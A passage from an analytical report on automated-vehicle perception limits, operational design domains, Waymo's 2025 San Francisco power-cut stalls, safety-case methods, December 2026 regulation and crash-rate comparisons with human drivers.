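| Rain, wet road | 30 m | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) |
| Rain, wet road, slower reaction | 30 m | 4 m/s² | 0.9 s | 12.3 m/s (44 km/h) |

The last row may be the most realistic. Vassilev and colleagues cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated cars in California, with wide variation.

A car that kept driving at 24 m/s despite the change would have only 18 metres left to brake after its half-second reaction. On the wet road, it would hit the object at about 75 km/h.

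Slowing down takes distance too. If the car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it needs about five seconds and 98 metres to slow from 24 to 13.6 m/s. It therefore has to detect the rain, or receive a warning of it, roughly 100 metres before its detection range shrinks. A forecast or a report from another car can provide that warning, but the car's own camera may not.

Setting a speed limit assumes that the car can detect obstacles far enough away to stop, and the same formula gives that minimum distance. It is 41 metres at ISO's example speed of 70 km/h on a dry road, and 21 metres at 40 km/h on a wet one. If a cloudburst cut the detection range to 15 metres, a car obeying the 40 km/h limit could still hit somebody.

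### New objects in good weather

The detection range in these calculations applies only to objects that the detector recognises. On a dry, bright day, the detector might find an ordinary car from 150 metres away but an overturned lorry only from 20 metres, or not at all. Every condition in the ODD would still be met, so nothing would trigger the car to slow down.

Engineers can't fix this by adding more exclusions such as "no snow", because they can't list objects that nobody has thought of. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle meets. It asks designers to plan for the difference between the ODD and the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the vehicle will work. SAE International likewise gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks inside its ODD and requests a new path from a remote worker. This works only if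 the vehicle detects that it needs help.

### Glare at the end of a tunnel

Some conditions change faster than a car can respond. Inside a tunnel, a camera sets its exposure for dim light, so the sunlit road beyond the exit may saturate its pixels. Until the exposure adjusts, the camera can detect objects only as far as the tunnel mouth. On a dry road, the highest safe speed would be 16 m/s at 30 metres from the mouth and about 8 m/s (30 km/h) at 10 metres. A car that entered the tunnel at 24 m/s, within its ODD, would be going much too fast by then, even though the weather had not changed.

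Engineers know where tunnels are and can calculate where the sun will be, so they could lower the speed limit near a tunnel exit at certain hours. But they can't plan this way for the spray from an overtaking lorry, because they can't map where it will occur.

### What counts as light rain?

ISO gives less than 2.5 millimetres an hour as an example of light rain, but doesn't specify the period over which to measure it. If 2.4 millimetres fall in five minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly total is within the limit, although the rain fell at 29 millimetres an hour while it lasted. A weather station several kilometres away might record none of it.

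The rate of rainfall is also only a rough guide to what a camera can detect. Drops on the lens and spray from other vehicles can hide a pedestrian after the rain has stopped. Reflections from a wet road are much worse at night. An ODD could allow both night driving and rain below 2.5 millimetres an hour after each was tested separately, which would let the vehicle drive in rain at night even though nobody had tested the two together.

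A manufacturer may also define a limit by duration, such as ISO's example of up to two minutes of heavy rain. Even at 49 km/h, a car covers 1.6 kilometres in that time, so the allowance is safe only if the car slows to match its detection range.

A better limit would use the detection range itself and require the car to drive no faster than that range allows. However, a car on an empty road can't directly measure how far away it would detect a pedestrian in dark clothes. It has to use lane markings or other visible features to estimate that distance, and a white line remains visible from further away than a dark coat.

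### When stopping creates a new hazard

SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may pull off the road or return to its depot, but it may also stop in its lane. Draft United Nations guidance also allows for different stopping places, such as the lane, the shoulder or the nearest parking spot, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

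Stopping in its lane can be a car's best choice on a quiet street but very dangerous on a motorway. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane because fog has cut visibility to 100 metres, and another driver approaches from behind at 108 km/h (30 m/s). The second driver can't see the stopped car until it is 100 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², that driver needs 120 metres to stop and would hit the stationary car at about 56 km/h.

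Regulators are beginning to address where vehicles stop. China's new mandatory standard, which applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027, requires Level 3 systems to be able to change lanes when a person fails to take over (GlobalAutoRegs). The international rules are weaker on this point. According to an SAE note summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the UN text doesn't require a report when a car reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, or define what counts as unsafe. The draft UN regulation will count as adopted in January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations, 2026).

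### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

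Some cars waited in place with their hazard lights flashing. Fortune (2025) describes others that stopped in the middle of junctions and forced drivers to swerve around them. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. At dark signals, there was at most about one long stop for every four or five successful crossings. Some of the long stops probably happened in ordinary traffic jams, where human drivers were stuck too.

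The failure was in how the cars decided whether to cross and in how Waymo supported them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the cars failed to detect the dark signals. Each car's caution made sense on its own, but together the waiting cars blocked streets and, in some places, one another. An ODD written for one car has no obvious way to account for how many other cars need help.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition should require a minimum level of safety. Under the current wording, a stop in a traffic lane can qualify, so Waymo could satisfy the definition and still obstruct a fire engine. Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a lane, as no human driver would, deserves to be called Level 4. He does not claim to know exactly what the cars' software was doing while they waited.

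Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests to remote staff, but it also removes some human checks. Waymo's account doesn't include how often staff had told a car not to go, which we would need to know to judge the change.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks regulators should now require proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). An earthquake could cut mobile networks as well as power, so remote staff might be unable to help.

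### Who enforces the limits?

SAE International assigns the job differently at each level of automation.

| Automation | Who must notice a problem | Who must bring the car to a safe stop |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | The driver | The driver |
| Level 3 | The car, which alerts a person | The person |
| Level 4 | The car | The car |

A taxi company's staff can also withdraw the whole fleet before a storm. Cities sometimes set limits too. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco now uses virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events.

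With driver assistance, the manufacturer may list the system's limits in the manual, but the driver has to follow them. Under rules published in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, only an automated driving system may let a person stop paying attention, because only it must handle every situation reasonably expected in its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in.

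Drivers using driver assistance must judge when conditions exceed its limits, which is hard to do from the driver's seat. A driver may see well enough through thin fog and not know that the camera can no longer detect the car ahead. The driver then depends on a warning, which Tesla's monitor often gave late or not at all in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

Automatic emergency braking is an imperfect backup. Kefauver (2026), in *Assessment in Specific SAE Level 2-equipped Vehicle Crash-imminent Scenarios*, describes tests in which a vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed another in the lane. At 45 miles an hour, the test cars braked automatically if the second vehicle came fully into view about 1.7 seconds or more before the projected impact, but they did not in two runs with about 1.5 seconds left. When automatic braking did begin, it was less than a second before impact, too late to stop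 from that speed for a stationary vehicle. These tests did not involve fog, but fog can also make a vehicle appear late.

### Sound engineering or hidden immaturity?

Supporters of narrow limits can argue that a slower vehicle doesn't need to detect obstacles from as far away. The vehicle on SAE International's imaginary military base, driving at 25 miles an hour (40 km/h), can stop in about 16 metres on a dry road. It needs about a quarter of the detection range of a car at 86 km/h, and a collision at its speed is much less likely to kill. A company can start with such a service, learn from it and add harder roads later. ISO expects developers to widen or narrow an ODD as they gain evidence.

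Critics see the limits as a way to make an immature system look finished. According to GSMinfo, the San Francisco mayor's office now believes that robotaxis work well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones. Cities can't control when power cuts and fires happen, so these can occur while the taxis are on the road. Cummings's readiness test requires a demonstration in realistic conditions.

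If a company can decide after each crash that the conditions were outside the ODD, no crash can disprove its claim that the vehicle is "safe within its ODD". An ISO rule makes this harder to do. When an ODD includes a district, everything in the district counts as included unless the manufacturer has explicitly excluded it. A flooded street in San Francisco would therefore be the manufacturer's responsibility unless it had excluded floods in advance. But ISO also lets the manufacturer choose the boundary, and it could exclude so much that the claim means little.

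How often cars end up outside their limits during normal service is a better sign of maturity than how narrow the limits are. A taxi company that parks every car before the fog thickens, on five mornings a year, is applying its limits well. If its cars regularly meet fog with passengers on board, it can't enforce its limits. Waymo's handling of floods falls somewhere between the two. It had tightened its weather limits by April 2026, and it saw the November storm coming, but two of its cars still got stuck. That is a small number for a large service, but it shows that a forecast hazard can reach the cars before the company has withdrawn them.

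## What can scenario tests, simulation and safety cases establish?

Tests can reveal failures and estimate how often a vehicle fails in situations like the ones tested, but they can't show that the testers thought of every dangerous situation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has to rely on assumptions about any dangerous situations the testers missed.

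### Choosing among a million combinations

Suppose an ODD has ten factors, such as rain, light, road type and pedestrians' clothing, and testers divide each into four levels. The number of combinations is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.

Running every combination once, at one minute each, would take about two years without a break. That count leaves out timing and behaviour. If a pedestrian can step out at ten different moments and cross in five different ways, the number of combinations rises to more than 52 million.

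Pairwise testing requires only that every two levels of different factors occur together in at least one test. Ten factors with four levels each have 720 such pairs of levels. Each test covers 45 of them, and about 30 well-chosen tests can cover them all. But there are 7,680 combinations of three levels, and 30 tests can include at most 3,600. A detector that works in any two of night, rain and dark clothing, but not with all three together, could pass every test. Many pairs of levels also occur in only one test. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 20% of such runs, there is an 80% chance that a single run won't reveal the problem.

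Testers can instead concentrate on dangerous situations and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of tests, p(x) is how often situation x occurs on the road, q(x) is how often the testers choose it, and c(x) is 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 0.2% of drives take place in fog, and the testers run 500 of their 1,000 tests in fog. If 50 of the fog tests end in a crash and none of the others do, the estimated crash rate is 0.2% × 10%, or 0.02%. A random sample of 1,000 drives would include only about two in fog.

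The accuracy of this estimate depends on the figures for p. If 1% of drives are actually in fog, the true crash rate is five times higher. A situation the testers never choose adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

Situation coverage is the share of listed situations that the tests include. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to dirty, damaged or badly mounted cameras. It lists 22 factors in five groups, gives each factor two or three states (a lens scratch can be normal, low or high), and combines the states within each group. Removing some impossible combinations leaves 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations in the five groups. Each situation becomes part of a safety requirement. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must find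 the pedestrians on or near the crossing with the camera in that condition.

The five grids contain 252 situations in total. Shahbeigi and colleagues keep the groups separate because combining them would give about 80 million situations. As a result, no situation includes both a misplaced camera and low light, which belong to different groups. The list of 22 factors also leaves out fog and reflections that create ghost objects. The researchers propose the grids but ran no tests. A company that tested its detector in all 252 situations would learn how it performs with one group of camera problems at a time.

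### What a simulator has to get right

A simulator mainly needs realistic positions, speeds and behaviour to test planning software. To test perception, it also has to produce images on which the detector makes the same mistakes as on real ones.

How well a simulation predicts a vision system's failures depends partly on how it models light and materials. The sun can be many thousands of times brighter than a shaded pavement, and a simulator that compresses this range may never saturate a pixel. A simulator that treated reflective strips as white cloth, which scatters light in all directions, would probably not reproduce the Honda Accord's failure to brake for a dummy in high-visibility clothing. The simulated camera also needs the faults of a real one, including photon noise, motion blur, drops on the lens and a delay in adjusting its exposure.

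Engineers can check a simulator by recreating real scenes in it and comparing which objects the detector misses in each version. Comparing average scores isn't enough, because a detector might miss 10% of pedestrians in both versions but miss different people. The simulator would then match the real failure rate without reproducing the causes of the real failures.

In the 2026 study that added fog to Waymo's photographs, training a detector on foggy images helped in simulated fog but not in real fog. The fog-trained detector scored only about a fifth as high in real fog as in simulated fog. The real-fog test also involved different streets and a different camera, so a company that relies on simulation has to match those as well as the weather.

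Simulators are more reliable for finding failures than for ruling them out. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian, engineers can repeat the situation on a track to see whether the failure is real, but they can't repeat all of the million simulated tests a car might pass.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a low sun dazzles a camera. Some other safety standards deal with broken parts, such as a camera that stops sending images. ISO 21448 divides situations into four areas.

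| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car brakes for a pedestrian in daylight, as tests have shown | Area 2: engineers know that low sun can hide a pedestrian |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has considered the situation, but the car would cope | Area 3: nobody has considered the situation, and the car could crash |

Engineers reduce area 2 by improving the system or by excluding hazardous situations from its ODD. They reduce area 3 by looking for new hazards. Each one they find moves to area 2, but the car is no safer until somebody fixes it. AAA's test with high-visibility clothing moved a hazard to area 2 for the Accord, unless Honda already knew about the problem.

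Nobody can measure area 3 directly, so the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case sets out that argument.

### From missed objects to crashes

Regulators want to know how often a car will crash, but engineers measure how often a detector misses objects. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect the two. They list the situations in which perception errors could cause a crash, calculate an upper limit on the risk from each, and add up the limits:

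crash risk per frame ≤ R + Σ (Eᵢ × Mᵢ × Cᵢ).

Eᵢ is how often situation i arises, Mᵢ is the chance that the detector makes a dangerous series of errors in that situation, and Cᵢ is the chance that those errors lead to a crash. R is the risk from everything missing from the list.

In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A lidar detector checks for the stopped car ten times a second, once per frame. The tracker drops an object only after nine misses in a row, and the car can still stop in time unless it fails to brake for about five more frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

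Salay and colleagues tested the detector on KITTI, a collection of recordings from Karlsruhe in Germany. It missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, they used the upper ends of the 99% confidence intervals, which were 6.7% and 11.0%. At those rates, if misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is about 0.001% in ordinary scenes and 0.2% in crowded ones. Weighting these chances by how common each type of scene is gives an M of about 1 in 10,000. They assumed one such approach every 500 metres and counted every dangerous series of misses as a crash, which gave an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame for this situation.

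Even a figure that low adds up, because a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. A risk of 1 in 10,000 every 500 metres amounts to one crash every 5,000 kilometres, or three a year for a car that covers 15,000 kilometres. This is a cautious upper limit, not a forecast, but no company could use it to justify putting the car on the road.

Breaking the risk down shows that the evidence is weakest for crowded scenes. They account for 89% of the limit, mainly because the test set had only 67 crowded frames and the detector missed the car in three of them. With so few misses, the approximation behind the 11.0% is unreliable. An exact calculation gives about 15.4%, which makes the overall limit about 16 times higher. Testing more crowded frames could lower the overall limit without any change to the detector.

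The assumption that misses are independent matters even more. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is of a type the detector never recognises, the chance of a dangerous series of misses is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the figure in the example. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may miss an unusual car in frame after frame, and they would calculate the risk from such a car separately.

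All the KITTI recordings come from clear summer days. Suppose the company also allowed driving in fog, fog accounted for 2% of approaches, and the detector missed the car in 40% of foggy frames. In fog, the detector would almost certainly miss the car in at least 14 of 55 frames. By the same cautious method, M would rise to about 2%, 200 times its clear-day value. The method can therefore include bad weather if someone lists it and measures the miss rate in it.

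### Is the list complete?

R is the hardest term to justify. Salay and colleagues give it no value in their example because they analyse only one situation. For a full safety case, they suggest starting with an NHTSA list of situations that lead to crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% could serve as a basis for R. They note that this assumes data on human crashes also apply to automated cars.

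That assumption is doubtful, because automated cars make different mistakes from human drivers. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded its record of how a woman had been moving each time it reclassified her, for example as a bicycle, which a human driver would not do. If the list covers 99.4% of crashes, the missing ones add about 0.6% to the risk calculated from the list, but they add 25% if it covers only 80% of automated cars' crashes.

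A list can also include the right situation but leave out the error the car makes in it. The worked example counts only missed detections and assumes that the car correctly estimates the position and speed of every vehicle it detects. The Cruise car that hit an articulated bus had detected the bus but misjudged the position or movement of the bus's rear section.

Conditions such as glare can also be missing from the list. Salay and colleagues put all unlisted conditions in the "normal" category. The miss rate for that category is accurate only if those conditions appear in the test images about as often as they occur on the road.

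Two teams can check for gaps by writing separate lists. If one team finds 40 dangerous errors, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The teams have found 50 different errors between them, so they have probably missed about 10. But the estimate will be too low if both teams tend to think of the same errors, which is likely if they have similar training and have read the same crash reports.

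This kind of safety case is harder to write for some newer cars, in which a single network does everything from processing images to deciding how to drive. Such a network may not produce a list of objects, in which case engineers can't count the objects it misses. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an October 2026 paper in which Japan proposes that UN regulators consider special requirements for these systems. One of Japan's concerns is that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

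### Mathematical proof

Formal analysis also depends on the test data. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. They ran its network on 11,108 images and recorded how often it confused one position or heading with another. They then replaced the camera and network with a table of these error rates, and a program calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway within a given number of steps. The calculation is rigorous, but it assumes that the images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. If the images came only from sunny days, the result might not hold in fog.

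### What approval requires in December 2026

Several of the rules in the five jurisdictions below require the manufacturer to show that its car is safe in the conditions it was designed for. None appears to include a fixed test of perception in rain, fog or glare that every automated car must pass.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the countries voting under a 1958 agreement approved them unanimously. A manufacturer that produces an automated car in one of these countries will be able to sell it in the others without further checks. A second agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has an identical set of rules. The rules under the 1958 agreement are not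 yet in force, because its parties can still send objections to the United Nations.

Manufacturers must describe the weather and light in which the car is designed to work, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They must also write a safety case, support it with simulation, track tests and road tests, and monitor the cars in service. A co-chair of the drafting group told a UN meeting in March that the rules rely on these measures more than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). A manufacturer whose car is designed to work in heavy rain therefore needs evidence that the car is safe in those conditions, but has considerable freedom to choose that evidence.

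In April 2026, SAE International proposed letting assessors request extra tests with different environmental conditions, including some at the edge of the ODD or outside it (GlobalAutoRegs). An assessor could, for example, ask for a test in rain slightly heavier than the car's stated limit, but no such test would be compulsory. The United Kingdom later pointed out that some requirements in the UN regulation have no specific method of assessment.

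Monitoring cars in service can reveal situations that the testers missed, but it won't catch every perception error. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well. But an automated car measures that distance with its own sensors, so it may not record a near miss with an object it never detected.

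The European Union already has its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, including performance requirements and tests. According to EUR-Lex, automated driving is so complex that manufacturers must also supply documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. The protection this gives in bad weather depends on which scenarios count as relevant and how good the evidence for them is.

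Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving cars in Great Britain must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has planned to bring the full approval system into force in the second half of 2027. The draft UN rules use a similar standard, a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A careful driver slows down in fog, so either standard could justify testing whether the car does the same, but neither specifies how far away the car must detect a pedestrian.

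In the United States, manufacturers don't need federal approval before selling a car. They certify for themselves that it meets federal safety standards, most of which date from before automated driving. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a project that examined how 81 of these standards apply to new vehicle designs, including automated ones. The nearest American equivalent to a compulsory perception test in poor conditions is the standard for automatic emergency braking, which includes tests in darkness but excludes tests in rain or fog. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

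California requires permits for autonomous vehicles, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced stricter rules in April. A manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to operate commercially. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, it must complete at least 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and submit a safety case. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must also meet requirements set by the state's Public Utilities Commission. These mileage minimums don't ensure much testing in bad weather. If 0.5% of the 50,000 miles were in fog, that would be only 250 miles.

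## How many miles would prove safety, and what does the record show so far?

A company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo has driven further than that, and its cars crash much less often than human drivers in the same cities. But its crash rate is an average over mostly good conditions, and none of the main studies shows how the rate changes in fog, rain or darkness.

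### The 250-million-mile calculation

Suppose a fleet has r deaths per mile on average, and one death doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is exp(−r × n). A long clean record is therefore evidence against a high r. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of r if it would produce such a clean record no more than 5% of the time. Setting exp(−r × n) equal to 0.05 gives

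n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r.

Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that American roads had 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, the number of miles needed, n, is about 250 million. California's 50,000-mile minimum for each phase of testing is one five-thousandth of that.

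Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, made this calculation well known in 2016 with *Driving to Safety*. They used the death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles.

Even a fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 250 million miles without a death. After one death, it would need about 395 million miles in total to support the same conclusion, and after two, about 525 million.

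In early 2025, Missy Cummings said on a Center for Auto Safety podcast that Waymo would need at least 250 million miles for a comparison with human drivers, and that this would take years. About 18 months later, by the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Its headline results combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether the fleet would pass the zero-death test.

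A much shorter record is enough for more common events. The table applies the same formula to four of them. The first three human rates come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They cover city roads other than freeways and count each vehicle involved in a crash. The last column assumes that fog makes up 1% of driving and that the human rate in fog is the same as the average.

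| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without one | Total miles needed to include that many in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to police | 4.06 per million miles | 0.7 million | 74 million |
| Injury crash | 1.49 per million miles | 2 million | 200 million |
| Fatal crash | 2.2 per 100 million miles | 136 million | 13.6 billion |
| Death (all US roads) | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million | 25 billion |

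Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026 in the four cities where it has published figures for both dates. At that pace, 25 billion miles would take more than 130 years. If the human death rate in fog were three times the average, 8.3 billion miles would be enough.

The calculation also assumes that the cars drive in fog. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports that Waymo's operating limits excluded thick fog, heavy rain and blowing sand but allowed light fog and light rain. If the cars never drive in thick fog, no number of miles will show how well they would drive in it.

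### Old miles and new software

The formula treats every mile as a test of the same system, but companies keep changing their software. Suppose a fleet drives 15 million miles a month and gets new software every month. A month without a death shows only that the version's death rate is probably below 20 per 100 million miles, a limit about 17 times the human rate. Miles driven with earlier versions are relevant if an update changes little, but an update can introduce a fault.

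Common crashes give quicker feedback. At the human rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would have about 22 in those 15 million miles, so a month is long enough to reveal a large increase. Most of Waymo's safety research combines miles from all its software versions because smaller groups of miles would give less certain results. The company notes that recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown quickly.

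Moving to new streets can change the risk as much as new software can. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of an automated fleet's expansion in San Francisco. The fleet first drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, it drove mostly in busier areas, where the expected human crash rate was over 30% above that average. Comparing both periods with one county-wide figure would have made the fleet look safer than it was at first and more dangerous than it was later.

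In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Denver gets regular snow, but Waymo says its crash record up to December 2025 comes from cities with hardly any. The company is also fitting its system to a new car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. If the cameras sit at a different height or angle, their images will differ somewhat from those from earlier cars, and the old crash record can't show whether that affects safety.

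### The insurers' study of July 2026

The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues wrote the comparison and had submitted it to a journal when IIHS released it.

Their main problem was that companies and human drivers report crashes by different standards. From 2021, NHTSA required companies to report almost any contact that caused damage, while human drivers often don't report even serious crashes to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, as do a third of those with injuries.

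Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents because many reports described the same event. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736.

They then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually didn't if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any disagreements. They classed 80 crashes as reportable and 79 as possibly reportable, and counted both groups, a total of 22% of the 736 crashes.

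Only Waymo published its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for its cars. The cars had 64 crashes that met the test in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | Driverless miles | Crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
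|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure means very little, because one fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo's San Francisco result probably looks worse than it should, because the human rate covers a wide area that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city. Kusano and colleagues give a human rate of 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles for San Francisco County alone, and Waymo's rate would be 73% lower than that. The Phoenix comparison may be too favourable, because Arizona's threshold for reporting damage is $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

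The overall human rate depends on where people drive, and Los Angeles accounts for a much larger share of human miles than of Waymo's. Weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage instead hardly changes the result, with Waymo's rate 67% lower than the human rate.

Because judging crashes from short descriptions is subjective, the researchers also checked the company reports for signs of police involvement. These appeared in 68% of the crashes they had classed as reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. The researchers concluded that their method probably overstates how many automated-vehicle crashes are reported to the police. But the last group is large, so the percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. Police can attend a crash without filing a report, so 180 may be too high. Even if Waymo's count rose in the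 same proportion, its rate would be about 64% below the human rate.

Waymo also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk. The study found no advantage for crashes with cyclists, but Waymo had only three of these, and the confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

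IIHS is independent of Waymo, but the study isn't fully independent because the companies supplied the mileage and crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues also warn that beating the human average doesn't make a car "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's researchers have published similar comparisons. Kusano and colleagues found that over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers, and 85% fewer crashes with a reported injury. A later company paper covered 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, reported 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

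Waymo's newest figures cover the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same places. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

Human drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo had about three. Although such crashes are rare, this difference is too large to be due to chance.

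The 82% figure for injuries depends partly on an adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, and it raises the human rate to match. Without the adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate. Readers can check much of this because the company publishes its mileage and identifies which federal crash reports it counted.

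Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for where in each city its cars drive. In San Francisco, it compares them with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure for the wider region. This adjustment helps explain why Waymo's figures for the city are much better than those of Teoh and colleagues.

### Why did Cummings find the opposite?

Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports Cummings's analysis of automated car crashes in California from December 2021 to November 2023. In her analysis, human drivers had 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than interstates. Waymo had about 1,000, more than four times the human rate, and Cruise and Zoox had as many as 3,000 and 4,000. The table compares her analysis with the two others, with all rates per million miles.

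| | Cummings | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2021 to November 2023 | July 2021 to December 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Cars | Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, in testing and in service | Waymo, driverless only | Waymo, driverless only |
| Crashes counted | Apparently all that companies reported | Those a reasonable person would report | Those with any injury |
| Waymo rate | About 10 | 1.28 | 0.67 |
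| Human rate | 2.24 | 4.06 | 3.77 |

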